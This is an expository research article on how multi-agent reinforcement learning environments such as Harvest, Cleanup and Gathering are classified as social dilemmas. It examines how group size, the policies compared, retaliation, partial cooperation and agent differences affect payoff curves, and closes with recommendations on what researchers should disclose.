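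In the paper's third environment, Externality Mushrooms, group size during training can affect behaviour even when the final game is the same. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split equally among everyone. The eater's share of a green mushroom is 1 point in a group of two but 0.4 in a group of five, which looks like the linear public goods game again.

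But the payoff curves for five agents didn't form a dilemma, and agents generally did better by choosing the cooperative policy. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. Agents trained only in the five-agent game almost exclusively ate red mushrooms. Agents that moved to the same game after starting in smaller groups, where the immediate reward for green mushrooms is larger, learned the long-term value of eating green ones.

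### When larger groups are harder to train

Larger groups can also do worse because non-stationarity makes learning harder for independent agents. But *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* cites work arguing that larger populations can sometimes help by pushing agents to explore.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested groups of two to twelve agents in a game called Escape Room. Some agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the others can leave and earn 10. The game required one agent to pull the lever in a group of two, three in a group of five, and six in a group of twelve. Ordinary self-interested learners earned essentially nothing in total at any group size.

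Agents designed to care about others did better, but the effect of group size depended on the learning method. In one method, agents estimated how well the others were doing and used the average estimate to adjust their learning. This method reached 93% of the best possible total with five agents, 69% with ten and 0% with twelve. Other methods achieved the maximum at every group size. The researchers attribute the decline to averaging over N − 1 co-players, which dilutes the signal from each one.

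In Cleanup, a larger group had opposite effects on the total scores of two kinds of agents that could see one another's rewards. Agents that disliked unequal rewards collected 820 points in total in groups of three but 345 in groups of seven. For agents that valued the others' average outcome, the total rose from 1,010 to 2,609. Either result alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about how group size affects the dilemma.

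Mohamed and colleagues measured the returns of trained groups, not separate payoff curves for cooperators and defectors. Even with those curves, Escape Room would fail the standard definition of a dilemma if cooperating meant always pulling the lever. If every agent did that, none would leave and all would be penalized, which is worse than if none pulled it. The agents do have a conflict over who should pull the lever, but two fixed policies don't describe it.

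Group size can also change how people behave even when the self-interested choice stays the same. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2014) found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a many-person prisoner's dilemma, although standard theory predicts defection in both.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would be to redraw the payoff curves of one environment at several group sizes. No such study of Harvest, Cleanup or a similar environment is known as of October 2026, though one may exist. Hughes and colleagues drew curves for five agents, and Guo and colleagues did the same with language models. McKee and colleagues drew a diagram for people playing Cleanup in groups of five.

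Comparing published diagrams wouldn't isolate the effect of group size, because the rules and policies also differ. In the seven-agent Cleanup diagram by Willis and colleagues, for instance, even the defectors tend to clean the river, and the cooperators just start cleaning at a lower level of pollution.

A controlled experiment could use Harvest without any beam, in groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The researchers would train restrained and greedy policies in groups of varying size, so that a crowd is not new to them, and then freeze the policies. The same policies would play at every size under the same regrowth rule, in three sets of matches:

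1. The map grows with the group, keeping the number of patches and apples per agent constant.
2. The map stays the same, so resources per agent fall as the group grows.
3. Five agents play with as few resources per agent as the group of twelve had in the second set.

The third set would separate the effect of scarcity from that of group size. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* similarly compared games with four hunters and either one or two stags. A second stag made hunting less risky, but the game remained a stag hunt.

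In a group of more than two, finding the signs of greed and fear would take only four mixes: no cooperators, one, all but one, and all. The remaining mixes would show whether the curves cross in between.

If greed appeared on the fixed map and among the five agents with scarce resources, but not when the map grew with the group, scarcity would be the likely cause. If it also appeared when the map grew, the number of agents would itself matter, perhaps because agents roam between patches and spread the damage. The equivalent comparison in Cleanup would first require a fixed share of the group to clean, and then require a fixed number of agents to clean.

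Researchers should also train new agents at each group size. If these agents stopped cooperating in larger groups while the payoff curves kept the same pattern, the larger size would have made cooperation harder to learn without changing the dilemma.

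## How much does the answer depend on the policies compared?

The classification can depend entirely on the policies compared. The same environment can be a prisoner's dilemma with one set of defecting policies and chicken with another, so a dilemma type describes the environment and the chosen policies together.

### One environment, two dilemmas

Suppose agents in a game like Gathering can learn three policies. A peaceful agent never attacks. A mild aggressor drives a peaceful rival away from the apples but backs off when a rival fights back. A fierce aggressor never backs off.

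Two peaceful agents earn 3 each. An aggressor, whether mild or fierce, earns 4 against a peaceful agent, which earns 1. Two mild aggressors earn 2 each, while two fierce ones fight throughout and earn nothing.

| Policies compared | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and mild | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Peaceful and fierce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | chicken |

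The map, apples and rules are the same in both rows, so the example shows that one environment can reduce to several matrix games. Leibo and colleagues' definition allows for this, and they note that a situation may offer several ways to defect. They also point out that many environments can reduce to the same matrix game.

Putting all three policies in one table doesn't settle which name is right. Suppose a fierce aggressor earns 1.5 against a mild one, which gets 0.5. The row player's payoffs are then:

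| | Against peaceful | Against mild | Against fierce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mild** | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Fierce** | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two mild aggressors are stable together, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and so are a peaceful agent and a fierce aggressor, as in chicken. The full game has both kinds of equilibrium, so neither name describes it.

The classification of Cleanup may depend on the policies compared. Hughes and colleagues' version had no fear because a group of their defectors earned nothing. The defectors in Willis and colleagues' version do some cleaning, so a group of them can earn something, and an agent that cooperates alone could earn less than that. Total reward in that version also jumped when a second cooperator joined the first, since it takes two agents to reduce the pollution. A lone cooperator may therefore waste much of its extra cleaning. This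 doesn't prove that Willis and colleagues' version has fear, but the argument that ruled out fear in the original doesn't apply to it.

The environment still limits which types of game are possible. If agents can't affect one another, a cooperator earns the same whatever its partner does, so R equals S and no choice of policies creates a dilemma. The same is true if two agents always divide a fixed total. They then average half of it each whether both cooperate or both defect, so R equals P.

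### Would a selfish agent choose either policy?

A payoff table compares two policies, but a selfish agent could learn many others. If one of them earns more than both, the table omits the option the agent would want most. This is a serious objection to many published tables. For example, the Gathering policies in Leibo and colleagues' tables had not trained on most of the settings where they played each other.

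Researchers can test for this by replacing one agent with a fresh one, freezing the others, and training the fresh agent to maximise its own return. The fresh agent has to beat both R and T against a frozen cooperator, and both S and P against a frozen defector. In a larger group, researchers repeat the test for each number of cooperating co-players, x, and the fresh agent has to beat both C(x) and D(x). Beating only one would show little, because the other labelled policy may beat that one too.

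Even if the fresh agent wins by finding a better way to defect, positive greed still shows that mutual cooperation is unstable, because a profitable deviation remains profitable however many policies researchers add. But an outcome that looks stable in a two-policy table may become unstable once a third policy is available.

| Type | Conclusions that survive new policies | Conclusions that need the check |
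|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | mutual cooperation is unstable | mutual defection is stable |
| Chicken | mutual cooperation and mutual defection are unstable | one agent defecting alone is stable |
| Stag hunt | one agent defecting alone is unstable | mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable |

Checking for better policies matters most for stag hunt labels, such as the one for the boat race, because cooperation can sustain itself only if no player can do better by switching policies while the others cooperate.

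Trained policies can be far from best responses, like those of the agents that ate red mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms. Training a fresh agent in the same way can miss this, because it would probably learn to eat red mushrooms too, and the defectors would then look like best responses. Researchers should therefore start fresh agents from several policies, including the cooperative one and one that learned to play alone.

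Passing the check doesn't determine the type either. In the example with three policies, the best possible return is 4 against a peaceful agent, 2 against a mild aggressor and 1 against a fierce one. Both two-policy tables pass the check because they contain the best response to each of their own policies, but they have different types.

### Agents that retaliate

Some policies are peaceful with some partners and aggressive with others. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* notes that an agent meeting strangers needs to cooperate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others. In Gathering, such an agent might rarely fire at a peaceful partner but often fire at an aggressor. A threshold on its firing rate would then label the same policy peaceful or aggressive depending on its partner.

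Counting such agents as cooperators can change the dilemma. Suppose two agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) for ten rounds, and the defectors defect every time. The cooperators either cooperate every time or play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The totals are:

| Cooperators | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
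|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 13 | 10 | −17 | 1 | stag hunt |

Defecting against a tit-for-tat player gains 1 point over cooperating in the first round but loses 2 in each of the other nine, so greed disappears. A small amount of fear remains because the tit-for-tat player gets nothing in the first round against a defector.

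The method is still usable, because retaliation can be part of a policy. Researchers can call a retaliating policy a cooperator if they say so and measure how it behaves against a fixed set of partners. Giving retaliators their own row and column is more informative, since a single "cooperator" row would average two groups that face different incentives.

How far agents can retaliate depends on what they remember. Leibo and colleagues' agents choose each action from their current view alone, so they can't respond to an attack that has left no visible trace. Willis and colleagues' networks include a memory cell. The language models in Guo and colleagues' OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest receive a record of what they have seen other agents do and can write notes for themselves. In both cases, an agent could respond to an attack long after it happened.

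### Conduct between the two labels

Two labels also leave out partial cooperation. Willis and colleagues give a public goods example in which the first part of a contribution is worth more than the rest. Suppose each of five agents can put any share of 1 point into a pot. The pot multiplies the first half of each agent's contribution by 4 and the second half by 2, then divides the total equally among the agents. A contributor gets back 0.8 of each unit from the first half and 0.4 from the second, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

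Suppose agents now exchange rewards, each keeping a share s of its own. An agent gains from contributing the first half if s is below 0.8, and from contributing the second half if s is below 0.4. At s = 0.5, an agent therefore does best by contributing half.

A researcher who compared only full contributors with non-contributors would find an average multiplier of 3 and conclude that agents cooperate fully whenever s is below 0.6. That conclusion would be wrong at s = 0.5, because the comparison leaves out the best policy.

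Researchers can add intermediate policies to the table or use regression. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses regression alongside Schelling diagrams to check whether greater cooperation goes with a lower payoff for the individual but higher welfare for the group.

This regression can use every degree of cooperation, but a single slope can't separate greed from fear. Separating them would require also estimating how the effect of an agent's cooperation changes with its co-players' cooperation. The estimated loss from cooperating when nobody else does would then measure fear, and the estimated loss from cooperating when everybody else does would measure greed.

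Any measure of an agent's partial cooperation must also reflect that agent's own behavior. In the earlier SocialJax suite, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in the Harvest games by the number of apples left on the map, which depends on the whole group. In Gift Refinement, they count the tokens that agents receive, which for an individual agent may reflect the generosity of others more than its own.

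### Agents that differ

For agents with different rewards or abilities, Demir and colleagues draw separate curves for each type, in four variants of Coins and Harvest.

In their standard Coins game, a red and a blue agent each gain 1 point for any coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Harvest has ten agents, which can remove each other from the game for 25 steps. The variants are:

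| Environment | How the agents differ |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | one agent's gains and losses are half the standard size, the other's are one and a half times |
| Coins, unequal abilities | when one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for the next 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | five agents earn 0.5 per apple, five earn 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal abilities | five agents have a wider beam |

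To draw the curves, the researchers stopped cooperators in Coins from taking the other agent's coins, and cooperators in Harvest from using the beam or picking apples where few remained. They ran five experiments with ten episodes each.

Both types of agent earned more by defecting than by cooperating in all four variants. This suggests that the variants are prisoner's dilemmas, although Demir and colleagues claim only that each is a social dilemma.

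The results with unequal rewards are less informative than they look. If the policies play as they do in the standard game, a high-reward agent's return is 1.5 times the standard return and a low-reward agent's is half of it. Such rescaling can't change the type of game. One of the older matrix games that Demir and colleagues reproduce also has this structure, with one player's R, S, T and P equal to 4, −3, 5 and −2 and the other's three times as large.

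If agents have unequal abilities, as in that version of Coins, which one is better off can depend on how much they cooperate. When both agents defected, the one that could make coins of its own colour appear earned less than the other. Its defections produced more of those coins, and the other agent took many of them.

Two agents can face different dilemmas in the same game. Suppose a sturdy agent earns 2 when both attack and a fragile one earns 0, while each gets R = 3, S = 1 and T = 4 as before. The sturdy agent then has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the fragile one has chicken payoffs. In the only stable outcome, the sturdy agent attacks and the fragile one stays peaceful. Both agents have greed, so the game meets Demir and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, but neither "prisoner's dilemma" nor "chicken" describes the whole game.

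Even separate curves omit information if the horizontal axis shows only how many agents cooperate, because it also matters which ones do. With two types of five agents each, there are 36 possible mixes of cooperators and defectors, but only 11 possible totals of cooperators.

### How much must agents care about one another?

The game type also doesn't indicate how hard a dilemma is to resolve. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) ask how much weight agents would have to give to everyone's payoffs for cooperation to become stable.

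They add α times the total payoff of both agents to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α that makes the best outcome for the pair an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation becomes stable when

R + α × 2R ≥ T + α × (T + S).

If there is greed, the selfishness level is therefore

α = (T − R) / (2R − T − S).

Without greed, the level is zero. This is always true of a stag hunt because mutual cooperation is already stable, even though agents may never reach it.

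Roesch and colleagues give the denominator as 2R − T, which is correct only if S is 0. Before using their version, a researcher has to subtract S from all four payoffs. For the peaceful and mild policies, the unadjusted formula gives a level of 0.5, but the correct level is 1. At a weight of 0.5, defecting against a cooperator still yields 6.5, compared with 6 for cooperating.

Caring about the total in this way removes greed but can leave fear. Roesch and colleagues show that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at its selfishness level if P > T − R. When S is 0, fear equals P and greed equals T − R, so the condition is that fear exceeds greed. This gives some support to Weng and Lee's description of such games as stag-hunt-like, although the games remain prisoner's dilemmas until the payoffs change.

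We can check the condition by adding a gentle aggressor to the earlier example. Against a peaceful agent, it also earns 4 while the peaceful agent earns 1, but two gentle aggressors earn 2.25 each. The selfishness level is 1 for all three aggressors because the formula doesn't include P. The table shows the payoffs after adding the pair's total once to each agent's own payoff.

| Peaceful agents compared with | Original greed | Original fear | New R | New T | New S | New P | What remains |
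|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild aggressors | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | no dilemma |
| Fierce aggressors | 1 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | no dilemma |
| Gentle aggressors | 1 | 1.25 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6.75 | stag hunt |

With gentle aggressors, an agent still does better by attacking a partner that attacks. Removing this fear would take a weight of 2.5.

Roesch and colleagues also propose a version for two-player Markov games. It uses the highest level found at any state where the agents face a dilemma, so one opportunity for severe exploitation can determine the result for the whole game.

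They found this too complex to calculate for Cleanup and Harvest, and chose weights by hand. A weight of 100 noticeably improved the group's results in both games. At that weight, an agent values its own reward only 1% more than anyone else's, so the experiment is close to training agents on the group's total. The experiment doesn't show how small a weight would have been enough.

### How much reward must agents exchange?

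Willis and colleagues' self-interest level measures how much of their rewards agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. It therefore accounts for fear as well as greed. In the example with gentle aggressors, agents must give away a third of their rewards to remove greed and about 42% to remove fear too.

In an environment with no payoff table, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training:

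1. Train agents that keep all their own rewards.
2. Reduce the share they keep in steps, continuing the training each time.
3. Find the share with the highest total reward.
4. Choose the largest share whose total is not significantly worse.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the exchange has to make them unlearn habits. The table shows results for seven agents around the estimated levels, averaged over five training runs. The p-values come from a test of whether each total is lower than the best one.

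| Share kept | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: p-value | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |

Willis and colleagues place the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. At the low end for Harvest, each agent keeps 29% of its reward and gives about 12% to each of the other six, so an apple it picks is worth about 2.5 times as much to it as one another agent picks. At the low end for Cleanup, it is worth twice as much.

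Cleanup seems to need more exchange, but the difference depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues count a total as worse if its p-value is below 0.1. At the common threshold of 0.05, keeping 29% would also be acceptable in Cleanup, and both games would have the same estimate.

The result still depends on the policies. Willis and colleagues treat agents trained on the group's total reward as fully cooperative, but in Harvest, seven such agents collected less than one agent could alone. The estimate might change if better cooperators were the benchmark. The result also depends on the policies agents start with. Agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, although they took longer.

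In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards didn't help. Total reward was highest with one defector in the group, so the game doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, which requires every additional cooperator to raise the total. The earlier project that needs three contributors out of five doesn't meet it either, for the same reason, though it does meet Hughes and colleagues' definition. Researchers should state which definition they use.

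### What should researchers disclose?

"Gathering is a prisoner's dilemma" is too vague to test. A testable version would name the policies, the settings and the measure of return. Readers also need enough detail to repeat the comparison:

- **Policies:** how researchers trained or prompted them, in which environment and for what reward, and what the agents can remember. Ideally, researchers would release the policies themselves.
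- **Labels:** the rule for calling a policy cooperative, any policies left out, and how each group behaved in the actual matches. Results with a second kind of defector would show whether the type depends on the first.
- **Payoffs:** R, P, S and T, or every point on both curves, with separate values for agents that differ. A reader can then check all the conditions.
- **Episodes and training runs:** the number of each. Willis and colleagues averaged 225 episodes for their Schelling diagrams, but took the cooperators for each diagram from one training run and the defectors from another.
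- **Error bars:** margins for greed and fear themselves, covering differences between training runs as well as between episodes.
- **Deviation check:** how long the fresh agents trained, which policies they started from, and what they earned next to the two labelled policies. Researchers should include failed searches, since a short or narrow search is weak evidence that no better policy exists.
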